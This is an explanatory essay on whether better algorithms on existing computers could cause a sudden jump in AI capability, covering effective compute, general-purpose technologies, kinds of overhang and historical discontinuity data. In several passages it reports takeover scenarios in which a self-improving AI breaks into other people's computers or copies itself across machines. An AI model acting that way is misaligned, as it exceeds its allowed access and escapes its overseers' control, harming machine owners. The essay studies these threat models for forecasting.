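# Hardware Overhang and the Historical Record: Could Better Algorithms on Existing Computers Cause a Sudden Jump in AI?

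## Compute, algorithms and general-purpose technologies

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved because their developers use more computing power and because researchers have found better ways to use it. Sometimes powerful computers exist for years before anyone works out the best program to run on them, a situation that writers on AI call a hardware overhang. When better methods are finally found, do AI's abilities jump suddenly or improve gradually? How dangerous would a jump be?

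The evidence comes from AI research and economic history, which rarely share a vocabulary, so readers need a few terms from each. AI researchers count computing operations and measure how few a program needs to reach a given score. Economic historians count output, workers and machines, and have long tried to explain why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

### Compute, for training and for running

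In AI, "compute" means computing power. For a single job, it is measured as a number of operations, each roughly an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a stock of chips, it is measured in operations per second. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is about the scale of large training runs now. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

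A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training for language models. In pretraining, the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer scores the model's attempts at various tasks and adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

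Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses additional compute for each answer, though only a tiny fraction of what training required. Copying the model takes almost no compute, so a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Training and running a model are less distinct than they once were. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes "test-time scaling", in which a model uses extra compute on each problem, by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and selecting one. This can make a model more capable than training alone did. Research spending also covers more than the big training runs, since developers pay for trial runs and failed experiments too. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026)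 reports that most of this went to research and development and that, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and its score on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs. The compute needed to train a program to that score has since fallen by a factor of about three every year. Compute here is measured in operations, not dollars, so cheaper chips did not contribute to the fall.

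Effective compute puts the machines and the methods into one number:

E = H × S

Here H is physical compute and S is algorithmic efficiency relative to some baseline method. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10²⁶ operations and finds a training method that reaches the same score with half the operations. S goes from 1 to 2, so the laboratory's effective compute doubles without any new chips. It can now reproduce its old model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or use the whole budget to get what the old method would have delivered with 2 × 10²⁶.

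Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a review by more than 100 experts, lists larger and better datasets as a driver of progress alongside compute and algorithms. In the formula, a gain from better data counts towards S, because it lets the developer reach the same score with fewer operations.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of E by multiplying three yearly trends. Compute per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on AI hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call conservative. They also cite a more recent estimate of sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5. The uncertainty in each factor compounds, so the tenfold figure is accurate to within about a factor of two at best.

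Two of the three trends belong to H, so if nobody added another chip, only the growth in S would remain, about threefold a year on these numbers. At the tenfold annual rate, a method that halves the compute needed is worth roughly three to four months of ordinary progress. To produce a sudden jump worth five years of progress, a method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 100,000.

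Running a model gets cheaper in much the same way. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of running open-weight models improves about threefold a year. Including hardware improvements, they expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The formula is a simplification, and some of its flaws matter here. One problem is that H and S are not independent. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, described several links between them. New software can let a program spread its work over many more chips, including hardware that was of little use before. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better methods. If the stock of chips were frozen, S would therefore probably grow more slowly too, though how much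 more slowly is an open question.

The definition of S creates a second difficulty. S compares the compute two methods need to reach the same score, so it has a value only where both can reach it. If the old method could not reach the score with any affordable amount of compute, the ratio is enormous or meaningless. Yearly efficiency figures come from comparisons where the old method did reach the target, so they are good evidence about steady improvement on known tasks but much weaker evidence about a method that makes new tasks possible.

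### Total factor productivity

Economists measure how much an economy gets out of its inputs with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Capital here means machines, buildings and other equipment. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of income. If output grows by 4% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income and labour the rest, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. That leaves TFP growth of roughly 2.3%.

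David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. They attribute much of the surge to electric power, which was an old technology by then.

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes everything the other terms leave out, from better management to errors in the count of machines. This makes it a poor measure of how good a technology is at any moment. The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey make a related criticism of growth models in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Until recently, the standard models treated technology as a multiplier on output, so better technology had to raise measured productivity immediately. Those models could not account for the "productivity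 paradox" of the late twentieth century, when computers spread quickly through the American economy while TFP growth sank to historic lows.

A gain in algorithmic efficiency can therefore come many years before a gain in TFP. S rises as soon as somebody has a better method working, but TFP may not rise until firms have changed their products, their equipment and the way they organise work. Finding an algorithm and reorganising an economy around a technology take time for different reasons, so a long delay in one is not in itself evidence about the other.

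### General-purpose technologies

The standard economic explanation for slow productivity gains starts with the idea of a general-purpose technology. Economists abbreviate this to GPT, which means something else in the names of OpenAI's language models.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea of a general-purpose technology its usual form in a 1995 paper. They described "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the general technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. David and Wright quote their example of the electric motor, which saved factories energy and also let engineers design the factory itself differently. On this account, the technology creates opportunities, but other people must spend time and money on the inventions that turn them into output.

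Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed a fuller test in 1998. In David and Wright's rendering, a general-purpose technology has four characteristics:

1. it leaves wide scope for improvement and elaboration;
2. it applies across a broad range of uses;
3. it can enter many different products and processes;
4. it strongly complements other technologies, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

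Items 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, report the 1998 test differently, with one criterion for variety of uses and two for complementarity. One complementarity criterion concerns other technologies, and the other concerns ordinary inputs such as labour, which become more productive when firms combine them with the new technology.

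*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts general-purpose technologies with the light bulb. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, though output per hour stayed higher afterward. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it keeps prompting new inventions.

Whether AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology was disputed a few years ago. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *From General Purpose Technology to Large Technical System*, called the claim premature and thought it might be wrong. It is much harder now to doubt that AI has many uses. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that proposed new uses for existing drugs, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These cases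 are weaker evidence for innovational complementarities, because in most of them the AI did the work itself. They do not show people in other industries inventing more because they had AI to build on.

The category as a whole is also open to doubt. Lipsey and his co-authors listed waterwheels, steam, electricity, internal combustion, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, along with ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg nominated chemical engineering. Lipsey and Carlaw later counted 24, according to Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand" and doubted that history was long enough to hold so many separate revolutions. They preferred a hierarchy with a few deep breakthroughs at the top, and ranked electric power above assembly lines and automated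 materials handling, which they treated as tributaries.

The historian Alexander Field went further, observing that the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly changed the economy, while the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects. Bekar and colleagues answer that a true general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, which rules out the pen. Cave and colleagues reject that criterion, and they seem to be right, because gas and electricity competed for the household market through the 1930s, yet no one excludes electricity for that reason. Bekar and colleagues are more convincing when they concede that the boundary between general-purpose and other technologies is a matter of degree.

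For the question of jumps, the criteria for calling a technology general-purpose matter more than how many technologies are on the list. Some economists include a prolonged effect on the whole economy in the definition. Studying technologies chosen this way can't show whether new technologies generally work slowly, because the definition already selects for prolonged effects. Partly for this reason, Bekar and colleagues define the class by the features of the technology itself. Their best illustration is the laser. Astronomers, hospitals and shops all use lasers, and many inventions depend on them, yet lasers caused no great disruption. They attribute this to lasers fitting into the existing economy, so that firms did not need to rebuild much before they could benefit.

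The starting date is also hard to choose. General-purpose technologies tend to begin crude and narrow, and no single day marks when they become general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990. Using the same productivity figures, an economist who counts from 1950 will measure a delay in productivity gains 25 years longer than one who counts from 1975.

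## What hardware overhang means

Writers on AI have used "overhang" for several different situations since at least 2008. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson over how fast a self-improving AI could advance. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky described three surpluses that such an AI could draw on.

The first was other people's computers. An AI improving slowly on a thousand processors might get thousands of times more compute, without any change to its program, by breaking into badly defended machines across the internet or renting more. The second was speed. Neurons fire about 100 times a second at best, while the processors of 2008 took two billion steps a second, and nobody knew how to use those steps for thinking. Yudkowsky thought that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". The third was experimental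 data that people had gathered but used badly.

Two years later, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg built an argument on the idea in a conference talk in Munich and an accompanying paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They began from a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made in various versions. It predicted that processing power greater than the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060.

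The doubtful step is the one from cheap hardware to working software. Sandberg's own summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Perhaps the scarce input was ideas. If so, it matters a great deal which input runs out first:

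- If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left over for more copies, and further progress will have to wait for more hardware.
- If software is the limit, hardware will go on improving long after it could have run a human-level AI. When somebody finally finds the missing ideas, there will be room at once for many copies, or for faster or larger versions.

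Sandberg called the second situation a "hardware overhang". He drew the slightly odd conclusion that people who think AI software is very hard should expect human-level AI to come late, but also more abruptly.

Salamon (2011) stressed that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may be good enough to run the first AIs much faster than human thought. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, preferred the name "computing overhang" and described AIs copying themselves across the available machines until they outnumbered people.

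The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a larger theory in his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the theory as an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for hardware, since a project could grow by several orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In this theory the extra hardware makes one system more intelligent, whereas in the 2010 paper it mostly allows more copies of the system to run.

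*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, settled on a narrower definition. It applies the term when enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If people can divert that hardware to AI, there will probably be many powerful systems soon after the first. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and will stay rare for a while.

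The term's meaning was still unsettled. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "hardware overhang" to mean an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. The concern is that small or poorly funded teams might then be able to build a superintelligent system.

### Four kinds of overhang

Most current uses of the word fall under one of four headings.

| Kind | In surplus | Missing | What releases it |
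|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time overhang | Machines that could run very many copies of a powerful AI system | The first working system | Somebody completes the system |
| Discovery overhang | Performance that existing machines could deliver with a better method | The method | Somebody finds it |
| Pause overhang | Chips that accumulate and improve during a restriction on AI development | Permission to use them for the restricted work | The restriction ends or fails |
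| Capability overhang | Abilities that existing models already have | Tools, skills and ways of working that would use them | Users and firms adapt |

The 2010 argument combines the first two. Years of failure to find the right software create a discovery overhang, and success then reveals a run-time overhang. A run-time overhang can also occur without a discovery overhang, since a lab could complete a powerful system by spending heavily, without any clever discovery, and still be able to run many copies of it.

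A run-time overhang is also easier to measure in advance than a discovery overhang. An analyst who knows roughly how much compute a system will need can estimate a run-time overhang by counting chips. A discovery overhang depends on a method that nobody has found yet. In the formula E = H × S, H stays fixed while S could be much higher, but analysts can only guess how much higher until someone finds the method.

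A pause in AI development can create a hardware overhang without any scientific surprise. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the supply of compute grows so fast that a lab that stops development for a year could then repeat its original research programme with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, leaving the rest as surplus. The interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this buildup of compute among the ways a moratorium could backfire.

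In commercial use, "overhang" now usually means capability overhang. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses the term for a problem that the leading AI companies face because their models are improving so quickly. He quotes an example from an earlier article of his about Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Thompson credited much of the model's appeal to changes in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. On that account, the model already had the ability, and users benefited when the software improved. Reed, summarising an interview about a possible halt to training new models, calls the same thing a "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing systems better even if no new ones arrived.

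A slowdown in AI development affects these last two overhangs in opposite ways. Thompson argues that slower model improvement would help the AI companies by giving customers time to catch up, which would shrink the capability overhang. The same slowdown would enlarge a pause overhang if chip production continued. So the claim that slowing down "reduces the overhang" could be true or false depending on which overhang the speaker means.

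### Counting the copies

The size of a run-time overhang is easy to estimate because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls this difference the "training/inference asymmetry" and measures it by how many AI researchers a lab can run just after training a model.

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Suppose that one copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to work at about a human pace. That figure is only illustrative. The number of copies the same machines can run is then

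N = C / (t × r) = 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11,600

where C is the compute used in training, t the length of the run in seconds, and r the compute one copy needs per second. Copies do not sleep. If each one works all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 2,000 for a full-time employee, the 11,600 copies put in as many hours as roughly 51,000 people.

The estimate is only as reliable as the value of r. If a copy needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the number of copies falls to about 1,160, and if it needs 10¹⁴, the number rises to about 116,000. The estimate also depends on the length of the training run. A lab that spread the same 10²⁶ operations over 200 days would need half as many machines, and at the original r could afterwards run only about 5,800 copies on them.

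This calculation does not require any hardware to have been idle, which is a change from 2010. Sandberg assumed then that if hardware was the limit, the first human-level AI would take up nearly all the machines its builders could afford, leaving little for copies. That is reasonable if running the AI takes most of the compute. But if training takes most of it, a lab can use all its hardware for one training run and then have enough to run thousands of copies.

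It also answers part of an objection from Bostrom's reading group. One participant doubted that a project close to human-level AI would still have cheap hardware left to buy, because it would probably have bought it already. That is a good reason to doubt that large stocks of chips would remain unbought. But it does not apply to the training cluster, which the project already has and can use to run the finished model only after training.

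A delay in finding the software would increase the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues' 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar compounds to a factor of about 58 over ten years, so after a ten-year delay a cluster of the same price could run about 670,000 copies of the same system. This is the surplus Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, and it adds to the surplus from training.

It is much less certain how much work the copies would get done. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 people working for ten, because some research has to happen in sequence and experiments take time. Yudkowsky, who expected very fast progress, made the related point that four chimpanzee brains do not add up to one human brain. Running fewer copies at higher speed, if the hardware allows it, would help with research that has to happen in sequence, but it would not speed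 up slow experiments.

### Hard cases

If a lab keeps every chip busy with a wasteful training method, it has no spare hardware in one sense, but there is still a discovery overhang if a better method would get much more out of the same chips. Figures on idle chips therefore cannot show whether a discovery overhang exists. The busy cluster can also contribute to a run-time overhang, because the AI Impacts definition depends on whether the owner can divert the hardware, and an owner with something better to run can stop the old job.

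Stopping is harder when the chips serve paying customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a lab whose customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If it moved the customers' share to capability research, it would give up its revenue to raise that research's share from 50% to 95%, a factor of 1.9. By the measure used earlier, where algorithmic efficiency alone improves about threefold a year, that equals about seven months of better methods.

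The chips that serve customers matter more for running a new system. The lab can replace the old model with the new one and keep serving the same customers, as long as the new model does not need much more compute per answer. Whether the chips are "in surplus" therefore depends on what someone wants to use them for and what they would have to give up.

A simple count is most misleading for consumer devices. A billion laptops that each perform 10¹³ operations per second, again an illustrative figure, would together perform 10²². That is more than 800 times as many as the training cluster above, and on paper enough for ten million copies. But each copy would need a hundred laptops, which would have to pass partial results to one another over home internet connections, and the copy would spend most of its time waiting. The laptops also belong to many different people. Yudkowsky's AI broke into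 other people's computers, but a company would have to pay or persuade the owners. The count would become much more realistic if somebody shrank the system until a copy fitted on one laptop. Until then, most of those operations do not belong in the run-time overhang.

A commenter in an online discussion of pausing AI argued more broadly that every technology known to be possible is in some kind of overhang from the time its first prerequisite exists until somebody builds it. Yet nobody, the commenter noted, says that flying cars are in "aluminum overhang".

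This criticism of loose definitions is correct. If an overhang is just one ingredient arriving before the others, the word applies to nearly everything. But aluminium is a poor comparison for chips. Flying cars need several things besides metal, and even with a perfect design, building factories and turning the aluminium into vehicles would take years. A chip can switch to a different program as soon as somebody loads it. The word "overhang" is informative when the missing piece is a program that the surplus hardware can run almost immediately.

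Run-time overhang passes this test easily. Capability overhang does much worse and is closer to the aluminium case, because firms have to change their products and working habits before they get much from a model's unused abilities. Discovery overhang passes only in part. The machines could start using a new algorithm quickly, but there is presumably always some better algorithm that nobody has found, so some discovery overhang always exists. People can sensibly disagree only about how large it is and how hard the missing method is to find.

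### Proposals to drop or redefine the term

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, proposes that people stop using the phrase, or at least define it every time. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless unless it specified the methods, since very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good ones.

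If the term has to stay, the post's preferred meaning of "compute overhang" is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This can be measured, for example by estimating how many chips and how much money a lab could put into a single run within a year. But it leaves out the 2010 idea entirely, because a lab that already trained on every chip it could get would have no overhang, however inefficient its algorithms.

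One reply defended the looser notion, that AI researchers may be one or a few easily found insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) on much less compute than today's largest runs use. AGI here means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The commenter granted that this claim is fuzzy but argued that it still matters whether it is true. Participants in the same discussion also separated overhangs before AGI from overhangs after it. Before AGI, the question is whether a sufficient algorithm will be found while developers can still make their training runs much larger. After AGI, the question is how much more intelligence the first system could get from the same compute by improving its own algorithms.

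The defender seems right that the idea is worth keeping, and the post's author is right that the phrase alone is nearly useless. Someone who names the kind of overhang, roughly estimates its size and says who could use the surplus has made a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

"Algorithmic overhang" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it when hardware is far ahead of algorithms, which most others call a hardware overhang. The first group names the overhang after what is missing and the second after what is in surplus, so two people can use opposite terms for the same situation, or the same term for opposite situations. A reader in one such dispute suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang", which is clumsy but hard to misread. If the name always followed the surplus, "algorithmic overhang" would mean that good programs exist before the machines to run them are affordable.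 AI Impacts described this alternative in 2018, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and rare.

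## The argument that unused potential leads to a jump

An overhang is unused potential. The conclusion that this potential will be realized all at once, and that this would be dangerous, depends on several more claims. People who reject the conclusion usually reject only one or two of those claims.

1. Existing hardware could support far more capable AI than anyone now runs on it.
2. The missing piece is an algorithm, and it arrives as one large step.
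3. Developers can quickly put the new algorithm to work on the machines they already have.
4. Nothing else, such as data, experiments or money, holds progress back. So capability jumps.
5. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time.

Only the argument from a discovery overhang needs all the premises. The argument from a pause overhang does not need premise 2, because only permission is missing and a government can restore it in a day, but it still needs premises 3 and 4. The argument from a capability overhang starts from a different version of premise 1, about what existing models could do, and mostly fails at premise 3 because firms take a long time to change how they work.

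The argument from a run-time overhang still needs premise 2, even though a finished system is quick to copy, however it was developed, and thousands of copies could appear within days. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that all software takes much more work to write than to copy, yet new programs rarely cause jumps, because each copy of a new audio player, for example, replaces a slightly worse one on the same machine. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one. The objection to expecting a jump from copying has become stronger since 2010, when no AI system was worth running in thousands of copies. Today, a lab that finishes a new model is already filling its chips with copies of the previous one, so the size of the jump depends on how much better the new model is.

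Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, makes a related distinction between the "sudden emergence" of AGI and an "explosive aftermath" in which AGI transforms itself very fast once it exists. People often discuss the two together as if one implied the other. Garfinkel thinks they are separate and that sudden emergence is less likely. The first four premises are an argument for sudden emergence, but an explosive aftermath could follow even if AGI arrived gradually.

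### What counts as a jump

The most systematic record of jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years ahead of that trend the progress came. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large.

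The researchers began with suspected discontinuities, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they looked for a metric with historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential. Then they compared each new record with the level the old trend predicted for that date. In their example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

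They examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one of a hundred years or more. In all they counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many of the trends were too ragged for much confidence, though, and only 14 discontinuities were both large and robust. These came from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the steamship Great Eastern;
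- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables;
- the Paris Gun of 1918;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme of these, at about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight.

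Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend, so they are rare but far from negligible. When the group wrote its page on AGI, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress, and it called the base rate "extremely low". Given the later count, that description seems a little too strong.

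A reply to *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reports checking 50 technologies, a sample its writer thought random enough, and finding big discontinuities much more often than the 5% rate discussed there. The reply also offered printing as a historical example of hardware overhang. Chinese printers had the technique but a script that was hard to print, and the same technique became far more efficient with the Latin alphabet. The writer later added that this story was probably wrong. AI Impacts also found no clear jump from the printing press, only faster progress, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

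The size of a jump also depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits to past data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

Two of the cases come from AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump, in 2007, was worth slightly more than five. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was also a jump of less than ten years, although the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. Two cases are very few, and ten years is a strange threshold to apply to AI.

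### Converting an algorithmic gain into years

When a trend multiplies by the same factor every year, turning a gain into years takes one line of algebra. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after T years it has grown by g^T. Setting that equal to the gain from a new algorithm and solving for T gives

years of trend = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

For an algorithm that arrives some time after the last improvement, the analyst subtracts the elapsed time, as in AI Impacts' example.

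The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of roughly two to six times a year for algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also estimates sixfold growth, the top of that range. One can also measure the gain against total effective compute, which grows about 22.5-fold a year if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold.

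| Yearly growth of the trend | A 10-fold gain is worth | A 1,000-fold gain is worth | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years | about 1,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | about 59,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | about 60 million-fold |
| 22.5-fold (chips and spending included) | 0.7 years | 2.2 years | about 33 trillion-fold |

So an algorithm that cut the compute needed by a factor of a thousand would astonish researchers, but it would be a borderline moderate discontinuity at the slowest rate and none at the others. With sixfold growth a year, a "large" discontinuity, equal to a hundred years of progress, would take a gain of about 10⁷⁸. No algorithm will deliver that, so the absence of a hundred-year jump in AI efficiency follows almost from arithmetic alone and tells us very little about the future.

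The thresholds make more sense for slow technologies. By AI Impacts' figures, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over the thousand years before 1945. At that pace, doubling it in one step would have been a jump equal to 500 years of progress.

Measuring a gain in years of trend shows how surprising it is to someone following the trend, but not how long anyone has to respond. Drafting a law, training inspectors or designing a good safety test takes about as many months whether the underlying technology improves by 2% a year or by 500%.

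Suppose a lab needs six months to test each new system properly. If effective compute grows smoothly by a factor of six per year, a thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years. That leaves time for seven full rounds of testing, each on a system with about 2.4 times the effective compute of the one before. If a single discovery delivers the same gain in a month, the lab gets one round at most, on a system with a thousand times the effective compute of the last one it understood. This gain would not count as a discontinuity under the AI Impacts thresholds, but it would make testing much harder.

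A fast trend can therefore make a jump look small when measured in years of trend, without making it any easier to deal with. This seems the best reason to judge the overhang argument by calendar time and to use years of trend mainly for comparing gains.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Most of the dispute is about premise 2, that the missing algorithm arrives as one large step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, made the best-known case against it in a 2018 essay on the speed of "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He argued that before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there will be a merely very powerful one that has already changed the world a great deal.

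Christiano also put the claim in testable form. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

The reasoning is partly economic. If a team can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transforms large parts of the economy. Investors look for such opportunities, so lesser inventions tend to appear before a great one. AI Impacts makes a similar point with an imaginary gun. Suppose a bullet travelling at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one. Manufacturers would then spend up to about a hundred times more to reach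 that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more.

The discontinuity data fit this fairly well. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to what people wanted. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend. Rough measures of how well a product did its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day, had 0.3, although there were only six of those trends. For example, the first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in power per unit of weight but no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

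The standard objection is that humans look like a jump. Chimpanzees have brains not very different from ours but do not build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering, so a small change that happened to help with engineering could have a huge effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so they will find the useful intermediate versions. This is a good reply about usefulness, but it is less reassuring about danger, because investment does not smooth progress in abilities that developers are not aiming at or that appear as by-products. By Christiano's reasoning, those abilities are the most likely to change abruptly.

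Yudkowsky replied to the essay in 2021. He agreed that a precursor nearly always exists, but argued that a design with most of the same parts often has almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did, and it produced next to no power. Whether a reactor's output dies away or grows without limit depends on how many new fissions each fission causes, and a rise from 0.999 to 1.001 is enough to change the outcome. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of the ideas of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

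In the reactor, a smooth input produces an abrupt output because of a feedback loop. A better algorithm on existing chips is not in itself a feedback loop, so the example applies to AI only if we assume that the new system quickly improves its successor. This assumption is Garfinkel's explosive aftermath, and it needs a separate argument.

AlphaGo, the program with which the AI company DeepMind beat the world's best Go players, is a more relevant example. Yudkowsky noted that it broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology. Christiano thought spending would explain most of the break, since earlier Go programs had often come from one programmer or a small group, while DeepMind put a large team on the problem. On this view, trends break in areas where nobody has spent much, and AI as a whole would be receiving enormous investment by the time it became dangerous.

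That prediction about money has come true. Anthropic's compute bill for six months was $8.9 billion, far more than an amateur Go programmer could spend. But even with heavy spending on the field, the big labs may ignore the approach that contains the missing algorithm, leaving it as underfunded as computer Go was before DeepMind. Both men also expected weak coding assistants to come before strong ones, so the steady improvement of these tools since 2021 does not settle their disagreement, although Christiano's view predicts it more firmly.

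#### An earlier AI on the same hardware

A 2019 forum exchange applied the reasoning in Christiano's essay to hardware overhang, which the essay does not discuss directly. One participant argued that before any AI becomes highly capable by using surplus hardware, another will come a little earlier and use the same hardware a little less well, because its algorithm or training data are slightly worse. The participant contrasted this with an AI that hacks into other people's computers, where there is a real threshold. The break-ins fail until the AI is skilled enough, and then each captured machine helps it capture more.

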